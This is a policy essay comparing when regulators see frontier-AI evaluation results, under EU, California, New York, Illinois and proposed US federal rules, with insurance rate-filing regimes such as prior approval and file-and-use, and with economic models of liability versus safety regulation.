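# When regulators should see AI evaluation results, before or after deployment

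## AI evaluation results and insurance rate filings

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, test them for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Governments are deciding whether an official reviewer should see the results before the model's release, on the day of release, or later, and whether the company must hold the model back during the review. US states have made the same two decisions about insurance prices for decades. Some forbid insurers to charge a new price until a regulator approves it, others only require insurers to file the price, and many have switched from one rule to the other.

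### What an evaluation report contains

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are automated, with a program scoring the model's answers to a set of tasks. Others, such as red teaming and uplift trials, need people. In red teaming, specialists try to get the model to give dangerous help. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

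Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is a recent example of a full set of results. It is dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages, and covers seven areas, including skill at cyberattacks, resistance to misuse, and alignment, meaning whether the model pursues what its developers and users intend.

The part on biological and chemical weapons shows how Anthropic used test results to reach a decision. Anthropic had marked a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Biologists who worked with the model rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, while one chemist gave it a 0. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help someone with basic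 technical training make a known weapon, so it assumed that it would. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Because of the cautious assumption, Anthropic applied safeguards, including filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. The scores alone did not determine these decisions, so a reviewer who received only the scores would miss most of the judgments they might dispute.

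Each evaluation result also applies to a particular version of a model. Anthropic tests snapshots from different points in training, some of them without safeguards, and its red teamers generally used an earlier snapshot than the one it released. A reviewer who waits for tests of the final version gets clearer evidence but has less time to read it. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, but its risk reports cover all its models at once and come out on a separate schedule.

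At OpenAI, evaluation results go first to an internal review. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says that a safety group inside the company reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether to deploy the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Developers already review their models before release, and governments are deciding when an outsider should take part.

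### From training to public release

Deployment happens in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes three stages: research, when the model stays in a contained test environment; internal deployment, when the company uses it; and external deployment, when outsiders use it.

Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos Preview in stages, with long gaps between them. Early signs in training suggested unusually strong abilities, and Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely, the first time it had done this for any model. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. Tests showed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April the company decided against a general release and gave access to a few partners, only for defensive security work. The public first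 got a model of this class in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release describes Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a configuration of the same model for a few trusted partners.

A rule that gave a government reviewer the results "before public release" would have set no date for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's staff had used it since February and outside organizations since April. Internal use also carries risks. The 24-hour review concerned damage the model might do to Anthropic's own systems. Some evidence appears only after release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessments draw on post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents as well as evaluations.

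### What a rate filing contains

An insurer that wants to change its prices sends the state a rate filing, the documents that set out what it will charge and why. New Hampshire's rule, *N.H. Admin. Code § Ins 5001.04*, requires a description of each rate change, the dates on which it would take effect, a memorandum on the actuarial calculations, and a notice if the filing includes a predictive model.

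The core of the memorandum is a forecast. Suppose a car insurer charges an average of $1,000 a year and projects from the cost of past accidents that claims will average $702 per policy next year. If 35 percent of each premium dollar goes to expenses and profit, leaving 65 percent for claims, the premium must be 702 ÷ 0.65, or $1,080, an increase of 8 percent. A reviewer can dispute the claims forecast or the 35 percent. If expected claims were $682.50, for example, the premium would be $1,050, an increase of 5 percent.

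Nobody can check such a forecast when it is made, and later claims may not show whether the rate was right. The *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work, explains that a rate is not proved excessive or inadequate just because claims come in lower or higher than expected. Reviewers therefore judge whether the filing is complete, lawful and well supported. If it is not, they send an objection, which is a formal question or demand for more support, and the insurer answers it or amends the filing.

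### Why states review insurance prices

State review of insurance prices developed while insurers could legally fix prices. Before 1944, insurers openly shared their data and set prices together, according to Tennyson's *Efficiency Consequences of Rate Regulation in Insurance Markets* (2007). Sharing data was useful because predictions based on many insurers' claims are more reliable than predictions based on one insurer's. Regulators also feared that competing insurers would underprice one another and go bankrupt. More than half the states regulated rates in some form by 1920. Federal antitrust law did not apply because the Supreme Court had held in 1869 that insurance was not commerce.

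The Court reversed that view in 1944, in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, which brought insurers' joint pricing under the antitrust laws. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempted insurers from those laws to the extent that the states regulated them. The states took this as an instruction to regulate prices, and every state had a rating law by 1948, according to the NAIC. Most states chose to approve rates in advance, as the economist Scott Harrington recounts in the policy magazine *Regulation* (2002).

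These laws typically require that rates be adequate, not excessive and not unfairly discriminatory. A rate is inadequate if the insurer could not keep charging it for long without risking insolvency. It is excessive if it brings in more than the insurer needs for an acceptable profit. Charging two customers different prices is unfairly discriminatory only if a difference in their expected costs does not explain the gap. Tennyson observes that regulators' emphasis has moved over time toward holding prices down.

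### One 8 percent increase under each rule

From the late 1960s, many states loosened their rate filing laws, in different ways and to different degrees. NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025) charts every state's current rules, so readers can see which would apply to the $1,080 filing in each state.

Under prior approval, the insurer files and keeps charging $1,000 until the regulator approves the new rate. Many of these laws have a deemer provision, which treats a filing as approved if the regulator misses a deadline. In Tennessee, the deadline for personal lines, the insurance that individuals and households buy, is 30 days and can be extended by 30 more. The deadline can also depend on the size of the increase. New Jersey promises car insurers a decision within 30 days on changes of up to 3 percent and within 45 days on changes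 of up to 7 percent, so the 8 percent filing qualifies for neither. California normally deems a filing approved after 60 days, but PropertyCasualty360's *Regulation of Rating Laws* (2014), a state-by-state summary, lists an exception for personal-lines increases above 7 percent. The 8 percent filing would then be subject to an outer limit of 180 days, which has its own exceptions.

Under file and use, the insurer must file before or when it starts charging $1,080, but it needs no approval. The regulator may still reject the rate later, though usually without refunds for customers who have already paid the higher price. Many file-and-use states also impose a waiting period, so the labels can be misleading about how long insurers wait. Michigan makes car insurers file 90 days ahead unless its insurance director shortens the wait, while a Tennessee insurer under prior approval waits at most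 60 days if the regulator doesn't respond.

Under use and file, the insurer starts charging the new price and then files the documents, within 10 days in Missouri and within 30 in Arizona. Florida lets car insurers file either 60 days before the change or up to 30 days after it. An insurer that files afterwards has to refund any part of the increase that the regulator finds unjustified. For example, if it raised a $1,000 annual premium by 8 percent and the regulator found only 5 percent justified, it would have to refund $30 on each policy sold at the higher price.

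In the textbook version of flex rating, insurers only have to file rate changes within a set percentage band, but need approval for changes outside it. Connecticut's band for personal lines is 6 percent and Rhode Island's for casualty insurance is 5 percent, so the 8 percent increase falls outside both. It would fall inside the 12 percent band of NCOIL's *Property/Casualty Flex-Rating Regulatory Improvement Model Act* (2026), a template from an organization of state legislators. NCOIL's band applies to the statewide average, so a filing inside it can still include much steeper increases for some customers. States also differ in how they treat filings outside the band. Rhode Island puts them under file and use with a 30-day wait instead of requiring approval.

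Under open competition, which NAIC also calls "no file," insurers do not file anything with the state. They must keep the data behind their rates and produce them if the commissioner asks. Wyoming follows this rule in competitive markets. In markets its commissioner finds uncompetitive, it requires prior approval, and a rate is deemed approved if the commissioner does not act within 30 days.

### Sight, waiting and silence

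The phrase "before or after" combines three questions that these laws treat separately: when the reviewer sees the information, whether the company must wait before acting, and what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond.

| Rule | When the reviewer sees the filing | Whether the insurer must wait | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval without a deemer | Before use | Until the regulator approves | The old price stays |
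| Prior approval with a deemer | Before use | Until approval or the deadline | The new price starts at the deadline |
| File and use with a waiting period | Before use | For a fixed period | The new price starts when the period ends |
| File and use without a waiting period | Before use or at its start | No | The new price stays |
| Use and file | After use begins | No | The new price stays |
| Flex rating | Usually before use or at its start | Only for changes outside the band | Depends on the rule outside the band |
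| Open competition | Only on request | No | The new price stays |

Prior approval with a deemer has nearly the same entries in every column as file and use with a waiting period, though the first counts as strict regulation and the second as a competitive system. Prior approval works much the same with or without a deemer until the regulator falls behind. Without a deemer, the backlog keeps insurers at their old prices, but with one, unread filings take effect anyway and review becomes a formality.

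As with insurance rates, when a regulator sees AI evaluation results is a separate question from whether the developer must wait for approval. A law could require developers to submit results to a government reviewer a month before release but still let them release on schedule. It could impose a 30-day wait and allow release if the regulator doesn't object, or it could prohibit release until an official approves it. The law also has to specify the rules for each stage of deployment, since a developer may use a model internally for months, or share it with partners, before setting a public release date.

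### Why insurance is informative

Car insurance is much the same product from state to state, but the rules for changing its price differ. Tennyson counted 21 states that actively regulated car insurance rates in 2006 and 18 that did so for homeowners' insurance. Rules also differ within states. Alabama requires prior approval for personal lines but lets insurers file and use most commercial rates if the increase is under 10 percent. In Canada, insurers in Ontario, Alberta and the Atlantic provinces may generally apply changes of up to 5 percent once they have filed them but need approval for larger ones, according to *The Price of Over-Regulation* (Caracciolo, 2025).

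States have also tightened and loosened their rules over time. Massachusetts tried competitive pricing of car insurance for one year and went back to regulation in 1979. California adopted prior approval in 1988, together with a 20 percent cut in rates. Elsewhere the trend was toward looser rules. The number of states with competitive rating laws for general property and casualty insurance rose from 22 in 1992 to 31 in 1999, according to Harrington's figures in Regulation. Researchers can therefore compare states under different rules in the same year, or one state before and after a change.

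Such comparisons are complicated because states did not choose their rules at random. Tennyson notes that many of the states that reintroduced regulation did so while premiums were rising fast, so a careless reader could blame the regulation for the increases that led to it. She also found that regulators with similar powers used them with very different severity. Researchers can study these differences in the filings themselves, which show what the insurer asked for and how the regulator replied. Nearly every state now receives filings through one electronic system, SERFF, which handles more than half a million transactions a year and stores the documents. Prices are simpler to review than frontier models, but no government has reviewed frontier models for long enough to have a similar record.

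## What AI laws and proposals require, and when

No AI law in force in California or the European Union requires developers to get official approval before releasing a frontier model, and the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027 won't either. The laws differ in how much officials can read, whether they receive it by release day or some weeks later, and what they can do about a model that is already out. Some US federal proposals would make developers wait before release. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed government testing before release, but they disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a release because of the results.

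### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale harms it calls systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), in which GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, describes one way to meet that obligation. Companies sign it voluntarily. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have done so, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

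A signatory must write a Model Report before it places a model on the market. It must give the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, access to the report by launch, so it can comply by sending a link that day. According to the European Commission's AI Act help desk, providers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the office should at least know that a model is coming. But the Model Report deadline does not require signatories to share test results before launch day.

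The full report contains much of what a reviewer would need to check the company's reasoning. Signatories must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The report must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and a general account of how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. The office receives all of this unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions.

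A company can also send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. For a model launched on Monday, March 1, 2027, the full report could arrive as late as March 22. The interim report must contain the company's justification for accepting the risks, an account of how it decided to proceed, and any information about wider changes in the risk landscape. The detailed evaluation results, the samples and the outside evaluators' reports can come later, with the full report. The public could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the test scores behind the company's judgments.

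The Code also covers models that change after release. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier justification, it must finish a new risk assessment and an updated report before it releases the change. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of finishing it, with the same 15-day extension available. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities and behavior have not changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one they have already assessed.

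None of this makes a company wait for the AI Office to answer a report, and if the office doesn't respond, the model stays on the market. Since August 2, 2026, however, the office has been able to act afterwards by demanding information, requiring access to a model for its own evaluations, ordering measures to reduce a risk, or making a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

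The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use these powers if the talks are not enough. It has begun to use the mildest power, formal requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

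Critics of the EU approach mostly want more enforcement of the existing rules. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories urge EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, so that the Commission's questions lead to evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also say that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. An earlier deadline for the Model Report would not solve this second problem, because the regulator would still need the capacity to verify the results.

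### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, relies on public disclosure. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card.

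Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves a model contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

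Under SB 53, state officials see the report when everyone else does, which can be at launch. They also see less than the AI Office does, because the company may provide only a summary and may remove trade secrets and details that affect security. It must keep the removed material for five years. The law directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to review reports of critical safety incidents, but does not assign any office to review the reports that accompany a release. It also gives officials no power to delay a model if they find its report unconvincing.

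The definition of deployment covers more than public release. A developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 seems to count, since the partners were using the model to protect software.

The state gets information about a model's internal use after that use has begun. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. These summaries are confidential. A developer on the standard schedule could start using a model the day after it sends one summary, and the state might not read about the risks for three months. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for less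 than three months before partners received it.

A large developer that fails to publish a required report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own published safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. It is small compared with the EU's, and the law has no equivalent to the AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn. A developer that discovers an incident has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

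*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defense of this design. It argues that policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The report also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. One writer went to California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report joined OpenAI.

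At least at the time of release, SB 53 gives the state more reason to trust a company's statements than means to verify them. The law punishes false statements and protects employees who report dangers, so lying is risky for a company. But a truthful summary can still leave out the test on which an outside expert would have disagreed with the company, and the law sets no time for the state to ask for it. Publication on launch day also comes too late for the many governments that, as Singer and colleagues observe, will want confidence that a model has had proper safety testing before they allow its deployment.

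### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text to align it with California's law. New York now requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. As in California, officials can read the transparency report by the time a model is released, but the developer doesn't have to wait for them, and nothing happens if they don't respond.

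Unlike California, New York will have a dedicated office to oversee the implementation and enforcement of its AI law. The act creates the office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurance in the state and is used to examining company submissions, such as insurers' rate filings.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed law, repeats California's timing for transparency reports and its quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, and adds two requirements.

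Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the engrossed text, the auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company has published, but cannot have a financial interest in the company and must report whether the company substantially complied with the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but by then the model might have been in use for most of a year. The audit also concerns compliance with the company's framework and the law, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could still pass.

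The second addition is a filing requirement for the company as a whole, though New York's act also has a section on disclosure by large developers. From January 2027, the engrossed bill forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The requirement applies to the developer, whatever models it releases, so it resembles an insurer's license to do business more than a filing for a particular price. Civil penalties under the signed law run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

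### The executive order of June 2026

At the federal level, early access depends on the developer's consent. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for voluntary government access to frontier models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft. The order explicitly does not require preclearance, and developers have no legal duty to wait for a reply before releasing a model. Officials may see a model and its results weeks before the public does, which none of the state laws guarantees, or they may see nothing.

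Insurance rules use the same periods. Michigan requires 90 days' notice from car insurers, and Tennessee's first deadline for a decision is 30 days. Insurers have to observe these periods, but an AI developer can decide how much of the 30 days to offer. The reduction to 30 days matters most for tests that need people, such as uplift trials, because they are harder to fit into a month than automated questions.

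### OpenAI's proposal and the missed deadline

In the same week, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed to make federal testing compulsory. Once CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response.

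Congress would also set a time limit. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI doesn't say how many days the limit should be, but suppose it is 30 and a developer submits a model on June 1. If CAISI finishes on June 20 and reports a serious weakness, the developer may release the model the next day, provided it discloses the weakness and how it responded. If CAISI hasn't finished when the 30 days end, the developer may release the model with no government findings to disclose.

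Fatima Faisal Khan objects to the deadline rule in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a markup of the proposal with the same title, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argues that without a veto, a "mandatory" evaluation is already close to advice, and that the time limit removes the remaining friction just when CAISI is overloaded. In her view, disclosure and later liability may be enough for most harms, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She proposes either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or changing what happens at the deadline, for instance by giving it a limited extension like the one insurance regulators in Tennessee have.

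Khan is right about the incentive, but a missed deadline would do less harm here than under a law with approval powers. An insurance regulator who lets a deemer deadline pass loses the chance to reject a rate in advance. CAISI would have no such power, but missing its deadline would deprive customers, journalists and other officials of a finding they could have read on launch day. That loss would be serious because public findings are the proposal's main pressure on a developer to fix a problem, and the proposal leaves open whether CAISI would complete an overdue evaluation after release. A second OpenAI recommendation might limit the damage by requiring federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A developer that wanted government customers would then still have a reason to complete the testing.

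How often CAISI would miss its deadline depends on how many models it receives. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that she thinks government staff could do the assessments themselves. Yet Anthropic alone released new models to partners or the public in April, June and September 2026. Five developers at that pace would send CAISI a model about every two weeks, and with a 30-day limit it would usually have two evaluations under way at once. OpenAI would reduce the load by exempting later versions that fall below a threshold for reevaluation. Khan says the scarce resources are experts, whom companies can pay more, and secure facilities for classified work. Computing power is less of a constraint because running a model takes little of it compared with training.

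OpenAI would pair the new federal system with an override of state laws on the same risks, replacing several sets of rules with one. It argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise and access. Khan worries that if Congress cancelled the state laws first and CAISI took years to develop its methods, developers would for a time face neither state nor federal requirements. The gap would probably be smaller for reports than for testing, because OpenAI wants federal transparency requirements modeled on the state laws, and Khan considers these the easiest part of the plan to put in place. Her main complaint is that a company would choose its own redactions. She suggests giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy, much as the EU Code already does.

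### Anthropic's position and the bills in Congress

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. As Khan describes it, the framework would set up a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's for aircraft. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, it would give the government a veto, with the power to block the deployment of a model that failed or reverse a deployment that had already taken place.

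Anthropic later circulated a bill in Congress that set a higher bar for intervention, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no license. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, a model would go ahead unless officials assembled a case against it and a judge agreed, whereas an unfinished review could delay a model if it had to pass tests before launch.

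In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. According to Khan, it includes incident reporting and implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan doubts that CAISI could meet a strict deadline with limited funding. A Senate draft would go further and let the government block models. The FRONTIER Act has been introduced in the House as H.R. 9925.

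All of these were still proposals in early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again. Uuk, citing press reports, writes that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. The new majorities may prefer a stricter design than this year's drafts. Until Congress acts, the United States has California's law and the executive order's voluntary access, and the New York and Illinois laws will soon take effect.

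### The closest insurance rules

The table matches each law or proposal with an insurance regime based on its effect at release. The comparison covers what the texts allow, not how reviewers have used their access in practice.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Closest insurance regime | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use; enforcement powers since August 2026 | File and use without a waiting period | Signing is voluntary, and the full report can come up to 15 business days after launch, as under use and file |
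| California's SB 53, at deployment | In force | File and use without a waiting period | The company publishes a summary instead of filing its evidence, and no official can reject it |
| California's SB 53, for internal use | In force | Use and file | The summary covers a period of use, and the company can choose another reasonable schedule |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | File and use without a waiting period | As in California, the report needs no official's agreement, though a dedicated office oversees the law |
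| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | File and use without a waiting period | Yearly audits and a company-wide disclosure statement have no counterpart in a rate filing |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | In effect; access is voluntary | Open competition | Officials may get an early look, but only if the developer agrees |
| OpenAI's proposal | Not law | File and use with a waiting period | CAISI tests the model itself, and could not reject it before or after release |
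| Anthropic's June framework | Not law | Prior approval | The government could also reverse a deployment after release |
| Anthropic's circulated bill | Not law; Anthropic promised revisions | File and use | Officials would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

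## Theory of review before and after use

Economists who study dangerous activities mostly compare two ways of controlling them. A regulator can set rules in advance, or the law can make a company pay for harm it has caused, which is called liability. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes already has a reason to prevent it, so the case for checking in advance depends on where liability doesn't deter harm.

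### When the threat of paying falls short

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that should determine the choice between liability after harm and safety regulation in advance. Companies often know more than regulators about the risks of their own activities, which favors liability. Liability can also be cheaper to run, because courts act only if harm occurs. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and it pays nothing if nobody sues. Both limits weaken its reason to be careful, while a safety rule applies regardless of the company's assets or whether anyone sues.

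A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives an example in which an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. Companies can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. Each company knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the range, so it has to set one standard for everyone. Its best option is to require every company to spend $86.12, the amount that suits an average company. Companies that could cause less harm than average then spend too much, and those that could cause more spend too little.

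Under liability, each company bases its spending on safety on its own risk, but it counts only the damages it expects to pay. For example, a company that could cause $100,000 of harm might have only $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued. An accident would cost it an average of 0.5 × $60,000, or $30,000, so it takes only as much care as $30,000 of harm would justify. Shavell compares liability and regulation under three sets of assumptions about what companies own and how often victims sue.

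| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best safety standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety standard | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, using both tools works better than using either alone. The regulator can lower its standard because liability pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. In the third case, liability is too weak to change what any company does, so the regulator has to rely on the standard alone.

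A wrong insurance rate is well suited to correction afterwards, because the insurer can usually afford to repay an overcharge and its records show which customers paid it. Frontier AI is a harder case. Developers know the most about their models, which favors liability, but the harm could exceed what they own. A developer with revenue just above the $500 million threshold in California's law might be unable to pay for $1 billion in damage, the point at which the law treats financial damage as catastrophic. Victims of a cyberattack may also never learn which model the attackers used.

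Liability can fail even when companies can pay and victims always sue. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, working paper 1987, journal article 1990) studies negligence, the rule under which a company pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. The company has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will require.

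This uncertainty has two opposite effects. The company might escape payment even after a serious accident, which weakens its reason to prevent one. Yet each extra precaution also improves its chance of satisfying the court, which strengthens that reason. If the legal standard is very unclear, the first effect is larger and the company takes too little care. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example. If the standard is nearly settled, as in their example of car accidents, the second effect is larger and the company takes too much care. Frontier AI is probably closer to genetic engineering, since courts have had little time to decide what testing a careful developer should do.

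A minimum safety standard can correct the shortfall. Like Shavell, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set this standard lower than it would if liability didn't exist. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a comment named after the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the proof needed one more assumption, but they considered it mild and kept the conclusion.

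### Testing, release and withdrawal

Evidence about a product accumulates first in tests and then in use, which a fixed safety standard doesn't take into account. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models both stages together. A product is either good or bad for society, and at the start nobody knows which. Before release, testing costs money and gradually produces evidence that everyone can see. At any moment the company can drop the product, keep testing or release it. After release, ordinary use produces further evidence at no testing cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. The model assumes that withdrawing a product costs nothing and can't be reversed.

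An official who cared only about society's welfare would set three thresholds for how likely a product is to be good. Suppose the official drops a product when that chance falls to 30 percent, releases it when the chance reaches 80 percent, and withdraws it if the chance later falls to 50 percent. A product with a 60 percent chance of being good would then stay on the market if it was already there, but would need more testing if it wasn't, because the official can still learn more before release without exposing anyone to harm.

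The company, by contrast, earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, bears none of the harm, and may receive only part of a good product's benefit. A vaccine, for example, also protects people who never bought it. Without regulation, the company would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

Henry and colleagues compare three remedies. Under liability, the company pays for the time a bad product spends on the market. If the company captures the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for the whole harm of a bad one gives it exactly the right incentives. If much of the benefit goes to others, full liability makes the company give up on promising products too early, so the best charge is less than the harm. Even then, the company abandons testing too readily, and when it does release a product, it does so too soon.

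Under withdrawal regulation, the regulator removes a product once confidence in it falls to a set level. The company keeps all its revenue until then, so it will test for longer before giving up on a product than it would under a liability charge that led to withdrawal at the same point. It could release the product earlier, because higher revenue makes each day of delay more expensive, or later, because a product released with stronger evidence is likely to stay on the market longer.

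Under the third remedy, authorization, the regulator controls both release and withdrawal, but the company decides how long to keep testing before it gives up. A company that captures most of a good product's benefit tests for too long, because it would also profit from a bad product that won approval, while a company that captures little of the benefit gives up too soon.

The best remedy therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the company. If none does, liability alone is enough. As the outside benefit grows, the best system combines approval and withdrawal with liability, which discourages excessive testing. Beyond a certain point, the regulator should drop liability and make both approval and withdrawal more lenient than the official in the example would, to keep the company from giving up. If a government has to choose between liability and authorization,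 liability is better when the outside benefit is small and authorization when it is large.

The case for approval here depends more on a product's benefits to others than on its dangers. This argument could apply to frontier AI if the models produce large benefits that developers can't charge for, but it would support lenient review. Henry and colleagues see the same leniency in aircraft regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers, and a 2015 audit found that one manufacturer had approved 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. A shortage of engineers at the agency, or close ties to the industry, would also produce this pattern. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight, and two of the planes later crashed.

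### What companies test and submit

A regulator can judge only the products companies bring to it. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) models this situation. As Carpenter and Ezell explain in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the company in that model starts with better information about its product, but the regulator sees every experiment. Because the regulator probably demands stronger evidence than the company would want for itself, the company has a reason to test more.

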